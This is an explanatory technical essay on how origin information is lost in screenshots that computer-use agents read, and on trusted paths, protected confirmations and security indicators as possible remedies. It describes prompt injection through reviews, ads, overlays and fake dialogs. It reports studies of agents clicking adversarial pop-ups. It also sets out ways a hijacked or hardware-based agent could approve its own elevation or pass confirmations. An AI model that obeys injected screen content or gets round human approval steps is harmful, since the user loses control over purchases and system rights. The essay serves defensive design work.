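# Trusted display paths and origin labels for on-screen content read by AI agents

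## How pixels reach an agent and why their origin is lost

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its graphical interface by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Most such agents receive the screen as a flat image, which records only the colour at each position. The agent can therefore only guess from appearances which program drew a button, which website supplied a banner, or whether a sentence on a shop page was written by the shop or a reviewer.

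The problem predates agents, since any program can draw a convincing copy of a login box. Operating system designers have two broad answers. One is a trusted path, a channel between the user and trusted system software that other programs can neither imitate nor intercept. The other is an origin label, a marker of where on-screen content came from. Labels can be in-band, meaning part of the picture itself (such as a coloured window border), or out-of-band, meaning separate data that travels beside the picture. Whether an operating system could supply such labels to an agent depends on what it records while it builds the picture, and on the stage at which that record is separated from the picture.

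Suppose a user has asked an agent to buy a product if the reviews are decent. The desktop has two windows open. A mail program shows a message from someone the user has never met, and a browser shows the shop's product page, with the shop's own price and Buy button, a customer review, and an advertisement in a frame from another site. A notification banner with text from a chat program has just appeared at the top of the screen. A small utility has also drawn a translucent panel over part of the shop page, and the Buy button shows through it. Content that one program draws over another's, like this panel, is called an overlay.

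### What the agent receives

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for controlling a desktop with Claude models, describes a typical observe-and-act loop. The model requests a screenshot, and the developer's software captures the full display and returns it as an image, a PNG file in the documented example. The model then responds with an action, such as a left click at coordinates measured in screenshot pixels from the top left corner. The software performs the click, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting actions. In that example, the image comes with an identifier that matches it to the request and the name of the toolset, but no list of windows or their owners.

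Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, write the loop as two functions. At step t the agent has the user's instruction U, its history Hₜ and an observation oₜ of the screen, and it computes

aₜ = Generate(U, Hₜ, oₜ), then ℓₜ = Ground(aₜ, oₜ).

Here aₜ is an action in words, such as "type this text into the Description field", and ℓₜ is the list of clicks and keystrokes that carries it out. Both functions take the observation as input, so hostile on-screen content can affect either one. In the paper's running example, a shop owner wants a customer review copied into the Description field. A sentence in the review may persuade the agent to choose the Title field instead, or the agent may choose the right field but click in the wrong place because of a misleading advertisement.

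Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's Operator and several other agents in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. They counted the failure to track where inputs came from among the architectural flaws, and blamed common design patterns more than any one vendor.

### From private buffers to one picture

On a modern desktop, each window draws into its own off-screen surface, and a system component called a compositor combines these surfaces into the image on the screen. Before Windows Vista, programs wrote directly to the memory that the video card displayed, according to Microsoft's *The Desktop Window Manager*. The Wayland documentation describes a similar process to the modern one for Linux systems that use the Wayland display protocol. A program renders into a buffer of video memory that it shares with the compositor, then reports which buffer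 to use and which area has changed. On Android, WindowManager tracks each window's position, transformations and stacking order, and SurfaceFlinger, the compositor, uses those data to merge the buffers, according to Android's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager*.

Up to this point ownership is plain. The mail program's buffer holds the mail window and nothing of the browser.

The compositor also needs to know which window is where, because it has to deliver clicks. Under Wayland it searches its scene graph, a data structure that mirrors what is on the screen, for the window that should receive the click. It then undoes any scaling or rotation to turn the screen position into a position inside that window. So for any point on the display a system component can find the window that would receive a click there, and it does so all day long. The older X system splits this knowledge. Its server routes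 the clicks while a separate compositor decides where windows appear, and the server can get the answer wrong when the compositor has scaled or moved something. (Anthropic's reference environment for agents happens to run on a virtual X display.)

The origin of each pixel is lost when the programs' buffers are merged into what Microsoft describes as a desktop image, which doesn't record which program each pixel came from. In the opaque parts of the example screen, each pixel still comes from a single program's buffer. Where the translucent panel covers the browser, each pixel's colour is a mixture of the utility's and the browser's, so an accurate label would have to name both.

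Screen capture usually happens after the compositor has merged the programs' output. When a user records the screen on Android, SurfaceFlinger composites the programs' buffers into a single buffer and sends it to the video encoder. The scene graph is still in the compositor's memory at that point, but it isn't sent with the image.

### A second compositor inside the browser

Web pages go through this process twice. Harrelson explains in *RenderingNG architecture* that Chrome always runs frames from different sites in different processes, even within one tab. Each process produces its own compositor frame, a description of what to draw and where. One other process, Viz, merges these frames with the browser's own interface (the address bar, the tab titles) and draws the result. In an example from Chrome's *Key data structures in RenderingNG*, where a page embeds a frame from another site, Viz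 requests a compositor frame for each connected piece of the page and combines them.

On the example screen, the shop page, the advertisement and the address bar therefore reach the operating system as parts of one finished window. The system's compositor could attribute the advertisement to the browser, but not to a particular site. Chrome did distinguish the sources before combining them, at least by site. A site is a slightly coarser unit than a web origin because it groups subdomains together.

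The review's origin is harder to recover because the review is in the same document as the price and the Buy button, and the same process lays out and paints all three. Harrelson lists twelve stages between a page's code and the pixels, and none of them deals with who wrote the text. The shop's server presumably has the reviewer's account on file, but the browser receives only the text of the review.

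### Three levels of origin label

The three points of loss correspond to three levels at which a label could work. A program label names the application that owns a window or region. A web-origin label gives the scheme, host and port that browsers use to separate sites, such as https, shop.example and 443. An author label identifies the party responsible for a piece of content within a page or window.

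| Part of the example screen | Program label | Web-origin label | Author label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail window, toolbar | Mail program | None | Maker of the mail program |
| Mail window, message | Mail program | None | The sender |
| Shop page, price and Buy button | Browser | The shop's origin | The shop |
| Customer review | Browser | The shop's origin | The reviewer |
| Advertising frame | Browser | The advertising site's origin | The advertiser |
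| Notification banner | System (draws it), chat program (supplies the text) | None | Whoever sent the chat message |
| Translucent panel over the shop page | Utility, with the browser beneath | None for the panel, the shop's origin beneath | Maker of the utility, with the shop beneath |

The banner row is difficult to label because the system draws the banner, but the message in it comes from a stranger. A program label that recorded only which program drew the pixels would attribute that message to the system, the most trusted name on the machine.

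Authorship is also the hardest of the three to pin down. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, settle for a two-way split. They count a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays, regardless of who typed it, and as operator-controlled otherwise. A posting time is therefore user-generated, because the poster chose when to post, while the word "created" in front of it is operator-controlled. This test also classes harmless content such as issue counts as user-generated, and it does not identify the reviewer. But it has a definite answer, so different labellers can be expected to agree.

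### Other views of the same screen

Some agents receive more than pixels. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model screenshots, code tools and the accessibility tree, a structured description of interface elements with their roles, names, values and supported operations. Applications or their interface toolkits supply this tree for screen readers and other assistive software. The tree often has gaps, but the bigger problem for establishing origin is that programs describe themselves, so a hostile utility can give its panel any name.

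Their system also checks the visible windows and their stacking order before it clicks at a coordinate, which shows that software on the same machine can obtain much of the information the compositor has. The system uses this information to detect whether the layout has changed since the last screenshot, but does not give it to the model as a record of which program drew what.

Agents that work inside a browser may read the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's tree of the elements that make up a page. Each frame has a URL, so the advertisement's web origin is recoverable. The review, however, is just another element among the shop's own, and the mail window isn't in the DOM at all. Choudhary and colleagues base their defence on dividing the DOM into trusted and untrusted elements, but they assume that the software running the agent already has this division, and obtaining it is much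 of the difficulty.

At the other extreme, an agent receives only the video signal. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes one built from parts costing under $30. An adapter captures the target machine's HDMI output, and a microcontroller plugged into the same machine appears to it as an ordinary keyboard and mouse. The agent runs on a separate computer. The video signal doesn't include the pointer's coordinates, so the toolkit finds them by moving the pointer and comparing screenshots. In one calibration on an iPhone, the differences also included the second hand of the clock icon. Such an agent gets no accessibility tree, DOM or window list, so without a second connection, a label could reach it only as part of the picture.

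### Prompt injection and Biba's rule

Missing origins matter mainly because agents sometimes follow instructions in the content they read. Prompt injection is text or an image in that content that causes an agent to follow someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to how language models work. Unlike a database, which can keep commands separate from data, a language model predicts the next token from everything before it. It enforces no boundary between a recruiter's instruction to score a CV and a hidden instruction in the CV to approve the candidate.

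Injected instructions can also reach an agent through a screenshot, and Jones and colleagues point out that defences which inspect only the underlying text will miss them. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on webpages or in images may override their own, and it runs classifiers over screenshots to flag suspicious ones. Seip and colleagues object that neither training nor classifiers can rule out a successful attack. They also cite a crawl of 1.2 billion URLs that found 15,300 injections, about one in 80,000. Injections are therefore rare on a random page, but attackers are unlikely to choose pages at random.

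The older approach is to prevent the dangerous reads altogether. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the report behind the Biba model, assigns an integrity level, il, to every subject (an active process) and every object (a store of information). Under its strict policy, subject s may read object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), so a high-integrity process may not read low-integrity data. Subject s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s). If s reads o₁ and then writes o₂, these two conditions together require il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁). The same holds for every later read and write, so information cannot reach a higher level than the one it started from.

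The screenshot of the example screen is a single object that contains a stranger's email and a stranger's review, so its level can be no higher than theirs, and an agent with authority to spend money could never look at it. MITRE states the general requirement that enforcement be as fine-grained as the policy; a mechanism that controls access to whole files cannot enforce a rule about parts of files. Labeling regions of the screenshot separately would let the rule apply to each region, but the guarantee would depend on assigning each one the correct level.

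The same report offers two looser policies. In the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its level falls to that of the lowest object it has read. David C relays a nearly identical proposal for language models, in which a model's privileges would drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. The 1977 report already criticized this policy because a single read can leave a process unable to do its job until it is restarted. The shopping agent would lose the power to buy as soon as the chat banner appeared. In the ring policy, a subject may read anything and keeps its level, but must itself check what it reads. An ordinary screenshot agent works roughly this way, with the model doing the checking.

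### Three adversaries

How much a label can help depends on what the attacker controls.

The most studied case is hostile content in a legitimate application. In the threat model of *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), a benchmark for phone agents, attackers publish product listings, posts and reviews through the normal channels and cannot alter any application or system component. On the example screen, they wrote the email, the review or the advertisement. Program labels don't help, because the browser did draw the review. A web-origin label distinguishes the advertisement from the shop's page, but only an author label distinguishes the review from the shop's own text. This case also includes some overlays. Jones and colleagues list layered elements within a web page among a remote attacker's tools, and the operating system's compositor has no record of those elements.

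The attacker may instead have written the utility with the translucent panel, so that a hostile application runs on an uncompromised system. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) assumes that the user has installed a malicious Android app, and reports that Android gives third-party agents no trusted indicator for telling a genuine system dialog from an overlay. It suggests reports of system state that an app cannot spoof, but these do not yet exist. *MobileProbe* (2026) notes that an Android app needs a permission that is off by default to draw over other apps. A notification needs no such permission, but it is brief and has little room for text. A fake dialog inside the app's own window needs no special permission either, and it has ample room for text. Program labels work well against this attacker because they would show that a fake "system" dialog came from, for example, a flashlight app.

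The third adversary has compromised the compositor or something beneath it. Every security guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For any label from the operating system, this base includes the compositor. Choudhary and colleagues explicitly include the browser and operating system in their trusted computing base and do not defend against their failure. Bigham suggests a separate device for people who do not trust the computer they want operated. The device keeps the agent's code off that computer, but the picture still comes from the computer, as would any label sent over the same cable.

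## Secure attention sequences and protected confirmation screens

In traditional login spoofing, according to the *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*, someone writes a program that looks like the system's login screen and leaves it running. The program can then collect the password of the next person who sits down at the computer. The attack works without a flaw in the operating system because the victim, like an agent with a screenshot, has to judge the screen by its appearance.

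The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, graded computer systems by how well they could protect classified information. Under its definition of a trusted path, quoted in *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* (Langweg and Kristiansen, 2006), only the person at the terminal or the trusted computing base can activate the path.

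The grades were stricter about who could start the exchange. A class B2 system had to provide a trusted path for login, and only the user could initiate it. Class B3 extended the requirement to other occasions, such as a change of the user's security level, and the path had to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". Who starts the exchange matters a great deal, because a user who sees an unrequested window has to judge from its appearance whether the system or an impostor drew it. Appearance matters much less if the user starts the exchange with a signal that only the system can receive.

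### From the keystroke to the genuine prompt

That signal is the secure attention sequence, a key press or other physical action that only trusted system software can receive. Johri and Luckenbaugh, in *Trusted path mechanism for an operating system*, a patent filed for IBM in 1988, set out a full design for Unix-like systems with several terminals. They had two threats in mind. A user at another terminal could open the buffers that hold this terminal's keystrokes and read them. Or one of the user's own programs, a database manager in their example, could carry a Trojan horse, which is hidden code that misuses the user's access rights. When the user presses the Secure Attention Key, the following happens:

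1. The keyboard driver recognises the key and notifies a signal generator in the kernel, the core of the operating system.
2. The kernel sends a special signal to every process that belongs to the terminal, and all of them terminate.
3. The kernel removes every process from the list of those allowed to use the terminal's keyboard and display, except init, the trusted process from which all others descend.
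4. It also cuts connections to the terminal that are already open, including those of processes at other terminals.
5. Init starts a new process and loads a trusted shell into it, and this shell receives access to the keyboard and display.

The user can now change a password, for example, and then leave the trusted shell, after which init starts an ordinary one. Killing the terminal's processes removes the Trojan horse but would not stop the eavesdropper, whose processes belong to a different terminal, so the kernel also has to revoke access to the terminal.

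IBM's AIX, a version of Unix, has a secure attention key that lets users check whether a login screen is genuine without having to spot flaws in a fake. IBM's *Using the Secure Attention Key* tells users to press Ctrl-X and then Ctrl-R at the login screen. If a new login screen appears, the path is secure, but if the trusted shell's prompt appears, the first login screen was an unauthorised program. This presumably works because a fake login screen has to run inside somebody's session, and the key gives that session a trusted shell.

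The drawback is that the key also kills harmless programs. In Johri and Luckenbaugh's example, it kills the user's spreadsheet along with the Trojan horse. A related design, filed four days later and granted by the European Patent Office in 1994 as *A trusted path mechanism for virtual terminal environments*, does not kill running programs. It opens a new virtual terminal, establishes the trusted path there and brings that terminal to the front.

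Linux kept the destructive version of the secure attention key, which Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, calls an "undefeatable" way of killing every program that could be posing as a login screen. A 1998 post on the Linux kernel mailing list explained that the key kills whatever has the console open, and init then starts a new, real login prompt. The key also kills some background services that hold the console open by mistake, including the mouse service and a task scheduler. One prominent Linux distribution had start-up scripts that left the console open in every service they launched. An administrator must assign the key before anyone can use it, and Morton adds that users "need to be taught" to press it before they log in.

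On Windows, the secure attention sequence is Ctrl+Alt+Del, which ordinary programs cannot intercept. Windows leaves other programs running but excludes them from the sign-in screen. According to Microsoft's *Interactive logon*, passwords travel over a trusted path if the machine requires the sequence; if it doesn't, malware can imitate the sign-in box and capture them. Windows has not required the sequence by default since Windows 8, according to the policy text in CloudInfra's *Enable/Disable CTRL+ALT+DEL Key Logon using Intune*, so most people who bought a Windows computer in the last decade have probably never had to press it before typing their password. Microsoft notes that not requiring the sequence makes sign-in easier for people with some physical impairments.

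### A separate desktop for elevation prompts

Users need to know where a prompt comes from, both at login and when Windows asks them to approve administrator rights for a program. The ordinary desktop is a poor place for the second prompt. Langweg and Kristiansen found that on Windows XP, any program could use the standard graphics interface to capture or alter the windows of every other program on the same desktop. Windows was designed on the assumption that programs sharing a desktop would cooperate.

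When a program requests administrator rights, Windows switches from the user's desktop to a separate secure desktop, dims the background and shows an elevation prompt, which the user must answer before doing anything else. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* states that only Windows processes can reach this desktop. The separation also defeats a trick with the mouse pointer, described in Microsoft's *User Account Control* reference for the secure desktop setting. Malware can hide the real pointer and draw a false one some distance away, so that a user who seems to be pointing at something harmless is actually pointing at the Allow button.

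The prompt also contains a simple in-band origin label, but only for the program that triggered the prompt. Windows examines the program's file to find its publisher, then colours the prompt grey if it can verify the publisher and yellow if the program is unsigned or untrusted.

However, the elevation prompt is weaker than the attention key because it appears at a program's request, so the user has to recognise it by sight. Microsoft acknowledges that malware can draw an imitation. If the user clicks Yes on a fake consent prompt, the malware gains no rights, because the click never reaches the part of Windows that grants them. A fake prompt that asks for a password may well obtain it, although the password alone does not give the malware administrator rights.

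### Confirmations that do not rely on the operating system

All these mechanisms fail if an attacker controls the operating system. A bank that receives a payment order over the internet can't assume the customer's computer is free of malware, so it has reason to want evidence that the customer saw the order and agreed to it.

Langweg and Kristiansen built a partial solution for online banking on Windows. They relied on an earlier result that trusted output plus a single bit of trusted input is equivalent to trusted input. Their server treats the transaction data from the user's machine as untrusted and sends it back with a random value. A small program displays both in a full-screen mode that other programs cannot alter, next to a secret animation shared only by the server and the user. If the data is correct, the user looks up the random value on a list from the bank and types the matching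 one-time code; otherwise, the user does not continue. Malware can still simulate keystrokes, but it cannot produce the code without the list. However, the design depends on an intact operating system, because Windows itself protects the display.

On phones with suitable hardware, Android Protected Confirmation removes that dependence. Its display code runs in the trusted execution environment, a part of the phone's processor isolated from Android. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the result holds with high confidence even if an attacker has compromised Android or its kernel.

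Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* describes a protocol that begins with setup. The app has the phone create a pair of cryptographic keys that can sign only messages the user has confirmed. The phone also issues certificates that attest to this restriction. The other party to the transaction, such as a bank's server, checks the certificates and stores the public key.

For each payment, the server then issues a nonce, a single-use number. The app passes the nonce to the phone along with a short text, such as a question about sending $500 to a named person. The protected screen shows the text. If the user approves, the isolated code returns a record containing the text and the nonce, and the app has the phone sign the record. The server carries out the payment only if the signature is valid, the nonce is the one it issued and the text is as expected.

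The last check is easy to neglect. The signed record can include extra data that never appeared on the screen, and Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* warns server developers never to assume that these data match the displayed text. If they did, an app could show the user one payee and put another in the extra data.

Android Protected Confirmation is the strongest confirmation mechanism considered here, but it is little used. The Android Open Source Project's source code change *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* announced that the interface would be retired. Every manufacturer had to maintain its own display code inside the isolated environment because there was no shared version, and few app developers had adopted the feature. Most used more widespread methods, such as keys that unlock when the user authenticates, which Android's developers called less secure.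 A later change, *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, withdrew the announcement to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's reference page of February 2026 still lists the interface with no deprecation notice, but the revert did not address the maintenance work or the low adoption.

### Whether an agent can press the key or answer the prompt

A secure attention sequence relies on a person pressing the keys. Windows includes a function that simulates Ctrl+Alt+Del, but only a background service or a program with "uiAccess", a status meant for accessibility software, may call it, according to Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)*. A uiAccess program must be digitally signed and installed in a protected folder. The computer's policy must also permit the simulation. If nobody has configured that policy, only accessibility programs already on the secure desktop can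 simulate the sequence, according to *Disable or enable software Secure Attention Sequence*. An agent that runs as an ordinary program therefore cannot simulate Ctrl+Alt+Del unless an administrator lets it do so through a service.

With default settings, such an agent can't see or answer an elevation prompt either, because it isn't a Windows process. If it starts an installer that needs elevation, Windows switches to the secure desktop, where the agent can't take screenshots or click, and the task stops until a person responds. This is very useful for approving an agent's actions, since the agent can't approve its own request.

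It also lets the agent detect some forgeries. If the genuine prompt never appears in the agent's screenshots, any elevation prompt that does appear there is an imitation, or somebody has changed the default. An agent that types a password it knows into such a prompt has probably exposed it. The rule doesn't apply to the many other password boxes that legitimately appear on the ordinary desktop.

Accessibility software complicates this arrangement because people who depend on it must be able to use it to answer security prompts. Microsoft's *User Account Control* reference describes a policy, off by default, that lets these programs move a standard user's elevation prompts to the ordinary desktop. The main example is Windows Remote Assistance, which lets a helper operate someone else's computer remotely. Microsoft reasons that programs that can respond to such prompts "must be highly trusted",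 so it requires them to be signed.

A company could sign its agent and install it with the same status as a screen reader. The signature would verify who made the agent, but not whether it was currently following its user or a sentence in a product review. Microsoft's reasoning works for a screen reader, which relays one person's decisions. An agent makes its own decisions based on what it reads, and a hijacked agent with this status could request administrator rights and grant them to itself.

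An agent on separate hardware avoids the software restrictions. Microsoft's rules for software would not prevent Bigham's HIDAgent device, for example, from pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del, and the secure desktop should reach it through the video cable like any other picture. Windows would treat its keystrokes as a person's. A newer Windows 11 scheme, described in Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, ties approvals to Windows Hello, which accepts a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. A face or fingerprint check would stop the device, but a PIN would not if the agent had learned it.

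On Android, an agent that runs as ordinary software cannot give approval on the protected screen, since even a compromised kernel is not supposed to be able to do so. However, according to the Android Developers documentation, confirmation prompts may be unavailable while accessibility services are running. Phone agents can use those services to read and operate the screen, so an agent's presence may disable the check on it. If an app shows an ordinary dialog when the protected prompt is unavailable, the agent could answer it.

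### What an approval covers

*Method for executing trusted-path commands* (Zurko, Casey and colleagues, 2003) has untrusted code parse the user's command. The trusted computing base then displays what it is about to do and waits for the user to confirm. This was meant to prevent the untrusted code from changing the command. An agent could take the place of that code with little change to the design.

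Suppose the shopping agent decides to buy, and the shop requires confirmation on a protected screen that shows the price and the payee. The utility with the translucent panel can't alter this text. If an injected instruction had directed the payment to someone else, the user could notice the wrong name and refuse. The shop's server would then reject the order whatever the agent did next.

An injection in a customer review could make the agent pick a worse product from the same shop. The protected screen would then show the correct price and payee, and the user, who did ask for a purchase, would quite likely approve it. The confirmation establishes that the text on the screen is genuine and that somebody agreed to it. It doesn't address why the agent proposed the purchase, which depends on what the agent read earlier, in screenshots where the review and the shop's own words looked equally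 trustworthy.

A trusted path authenticates a single exchange and leaves the rest of the screen unlabelled, so an agent's screenshots look the same after an approval as before it. The Orange Book required B2 and B3 systems to provide a trusted path and, separately, to label data and keep each label unambiguously paired with its data on export. Those labels recorded how secret the data were, not where they came from. Permanent marks on the screen can also cover the time between prompts.

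Something must also trigger the confirmation. Windows shows an elevation prompt when a program requests administrator rights, but buying something in a browser, sending an email, or deleting the user's own documents doesn't require those rights. When a click makes a purchase, the operating system receives only the click's position in the browser's window and no information about the payment. Android's design lets the app and the server, which have that information, decide when to ask for confirmation. This works for shops and banks that take part, but leaves the agent unsupervised everywhere else.

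### Approval without reading

People stop reading prompts they see often. A protected screen guarantees that the text is genuine, but this doesn't help a user who approves it by reflex. Android Developers describe the signature as evidence that the user "has seen the statement and has agreed to it", but no hardware can establish that the user thought about it. Langweg and Kristiansen's banking design requires slightly more effort because the user has to look up a code, though a hurried customer can still copy the code without checking the amount.

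Some indirect evidence suggests that people tire of such prompts. According to Packt's *User Account Control*, administrators at some companies switch off Windows elevation prompts because users find them annoying. This doesn't show how often people who keep the prompts approve them without reading them, which one would want to know before relying on the prompts to supervise an agent.

Agents are likely to make the problem worse. A user who has just started an installer expects an elevation prompt and knows roughly what it should contain. An agent's prompt concerns a step the user did not choose and may arrive while they are busy with something else, so they would have to read it more carefully. A single task can also take dozens of clicks, and if each one needed approval, the user might as well do the task by hand.

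Microsoft's Administrator protection requires a separate approval for every administrative operation, which may be tolerable because most people perform few of them. The same reasoning suggests reserving protected confirmations for actions that are rare, consequential and easy to describe in one line, such as a payment to a named person. Android's interface rejects prompts that are too long, which pushes developers toward such actions. A prompt that short can't show an agent's subtler mistakes, such as trusting the wrong review.

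## Trusted indicators and whether people and models heed them

A system can keep a mark on the screen, such as a padlock, a coloured bar or a window border, to show where content comes from between the exchanges that a trusted path protects. These marks are in-band labels, meaning they share the screen with content whose author may want to copy them.

Ye, Smith and Anthony described this problem with two functions in *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (2005). When a user opens page P from server A, the browser draws content(P), which the server supplies, and status(P, A), the browser's report about the server and the connection. A dishonest server A can deceive the user with a page P_A if content(P_A) looks like status(P_B, B), the report for an honest server B. To prevent this, the browser must make its reports look different from anything a server can draw. It must also always show some status,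 because a forger could fill an empty space with a fake one.

The browsers of the time met neither condition. A web page could open a window without the browser's own bars and show pictures of them in their place, with a padlock and a false certificate.

### Marks that are hard to imitate

One defence is to reserve part of the screen so that applications cannot draw on it. Filyanov, Nas and colleagues, in *On the Usability of Secure GUIs*, tested a reserved status bar on laptops that ran an ordinary Windows system beside a locked-down environment for university services. The bar named the environment in use. A forger could draw a similar bar only elsewhere on the screen.

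A browser's address bar gives weaker protection because it belongs to a window, and windows can appear anywhere. Ye and colleagues considered forbidding pages to hide the address bar but rejected the idea, partly because warning boxes don't have one and partly because a page could still show a picture of a whole window, including its bars.

Another defence is a secret shared with the user. Several banks asked customers to choose a picture, which the bank then displayed above the password field at every login. Langweg and Kristiansen's secret animation, described earlier, works the same way. An attacker who has never seen the picture can't reproduce it. However, the picture is the same at every login, so an attacker who sees it once can use it in later forgeries. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) point out in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* that an attacker between the customer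 and the bank can also fetch the picture from the bank and show it to the customer.

If a mark changes unpredictably, an attacker can't fake it with an old copy. Ye and colleagues built such a mark into the open-source browser Mozilla and called it synchronized random dynamic boundaries.

### Borders that change at random

The modified browser put an orange border around windows that contained only its own material and a blue border around windows with anything from a server. A page could contain a picture of an orange-bordered window, so the borders also switched between a raised and a sunken style. Every half second, the browser's code read a random bit and set the style of every genuine border to match. The server could not read the bit, so a border drawn inside a page would soon stop matching the real ones.

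A forger who guesses each bit has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of getting all k bits right. A user who watches for five seconds sees ten bits, so the forger's chance is about one in a thousand.

Mozilla sometimes froze its other windows while it showed a warning, so their borders stopped changing. Ye and colleagues therefore added a small separate window that kept changing with the random bit, so users could always compare a border with it.

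Thirty-seven students, more than half of them in computer science or engineering, tested the design. The researchers explained the two signals, colour and synchronization, and then gave the students five seconds to look at each set of windows. Without the reference window, 70% recognised a trusted window and 87% an untrusted one. With it, both figures were 89%. The test with the reference window used a different kind of browser window and always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

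The results were good, but participants knew exactly what to look for, and about one in nine still misjudged the untrusted window under the better method. Some students did not notice the static border in the first session. Ye and colleagues wanted further tests with people who were browsing quickly and thinking about something else.

An agent that works from screenshots would get less protection from this design than a person does. A screenshot shows only one state of the border, so a forger has an even chance of matching it. The agent would need ten screenshots, each taken after a new random bit, to get the protection a person gets in five seconds. In the prototype, the genuine borders also changed one after another over about a second, so a screenshot could show them in different states and make a real window look forged. Software that could read the current bit from the browser could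 instead find out from the browser directly which windows are genuine.

The borders also protect only against web content. Ye and colleagues did not try to defend against hostile programs on the user's machine. The utility in the example screen could presumably copy the reference window if the operating system let it capture the display.

### When a familiar sign disappears

A shared picture protects a customer only if the customer stops when it is missing. Schechter and colleagues tested this with 67 customers of one bank, who had to look up such things as the date of their last statement. Some used their own accounts, and others played a role with a test account. The researchers removed one protection after another, always in the same order:

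| What the customers encountered | Entered their password |
|---|---|
| No padlock or other sign of an encrypted connection | 63 of 63 |
| A maintenance notice in place of their chosen picture | 58 of 60 |
| A full-page browser warning before the password page | 30 of 57 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped people whose responses they could not confirm. Customers who used their own accounts were more careful than the role players, but 23 of 25 still logged in when their picture was missing, and 8 of 22 continued past the warning. The fixed order makes it hard to compare the protections, because people who reached the warning had already passed two other signs of trouble.

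In the later *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, how well the pictures worked did not depend on the payment people received, how strongly the study primed them to think about security, or how familiar they were with the picture. The payment and priming results are evidence against the possibility that artificial laboratory conditions had made people careless.

The banks' advice may have added to the problem. Some told customers that a correct picture meant the site was genuine and it was safe to enter a password. At least one participant in the 2007 study saw a browser warning but logged in because the picture was correct.

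### Browser windows inside web pages

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) asked 27 people to classify 12 sites as real or fraudulent. Participants used Internet Explorer 7, which turned its address bar green for businesses that had passed a stricter identity check. Some of the fraudulent pages forged the browser's security indicators by displaying an imitation browser window with what looked like the real site inside. The imitation window had a working padlock, and users could drag it, but only within the page.

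Participants judged these imitation windows legitimate 63% of the time. Only three people caught all three fakes. Two had tried browser features that the imitation lacked, and the third distrusted every pop-up window. The green address bar did not help people detect the fakes.

Participants who had read part of the browser's help file were more likely than the control group to accept the imitation windows. Several of them thought every fraudulent page would trigger a warning, so they took the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. The groups were small, but this misunderstanding is easy to make. All participants were also told to look for fraudulent sites, so people who are just trying to pay a bill would probably do worse.

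In a standards discussion of the paper, Staikos (2007), a browser developer, replied that only a customizable interface could counter such attacks, unless the user inspected the window closely. The experiment by Jackson and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that customization would be enough. Some of the imitation windows had the wrong colour scheme for the computer, and participants accepted them just as often as matching ones. The researchers had not told participants to watch the colours, so training might help, but most participants had trouble seeing the difference even when it was pointed out to them afterwards.

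### Forged marks and ignored marks

A trusted indicator can fail because someone forges it or because the reader ignores a genuine one. Both happened with the imitation browser windows, where people believed a fake address bar and overlooked the real one in the surrounding window.

Filyanov and colleagues tested whether people heed a status bar that shows which environment they are in and that no application can forge. They asked students to complete four tasks, two of which required their own student number and PIN. The analysis covered 22 students, after the researchers excluded four who had stayed in the university environment throughout. In the first PIN task, 20 of the 22 correctly switched to the university environment. Before the second, the researchers secretly started a fake university application in the Windows environment, and only 11 students switched. The other 11 were about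 to trust the fake application, even though the bar correctly showed that they were in Windows.

Most of these students understood the bar, since they had used it correctly minutes earlier. But a convincing application in the middle of the screen outweighed it, so a stronger guarantee that the bar was genuine would not have helped them.

Interrupting people with a warning works better than waiting for them to notice a problem. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, lookalike web addresses fooled people 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning and 11% of the time when it marked the page as suspicious. But a browser can only warn about pages it has already identified as suspicious.

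### Pop-ups and a truthful notice

An agent might notice marks more reliably than a person, because it doesn't get bored or hurry and its model processes the whole screenshot, including the edges that people overlook. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) provides some evidence on this, but only for models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

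One study added pop-ups to 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. The main test assumed an unusually well-informed attacker, who knew the user's request and made the pop-up appear relevant to it. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present, and no model was much safer than the others. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots on the desktop, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o on the web.

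Telling the agents in their system prompt to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that the agents could not tell pop-ups from other parts of the screen. If they are right, an origin label might help agents make that distinction.

They also tried something close to a label. In some runs, the pop-up carried the word "advertisement" where it had previously said "OK":

| Agent | Clicked with "OK" | Clicked with the notice | Relative reduction |
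|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, desktop, screenshots only | 93.3% | 66.5% | 29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, desktop, tagged screenshots and accessibility tree | 91.8% | 77.9% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, web, tagged screenshots and accessibility tree | 62.1% | 56.7% | 9% |

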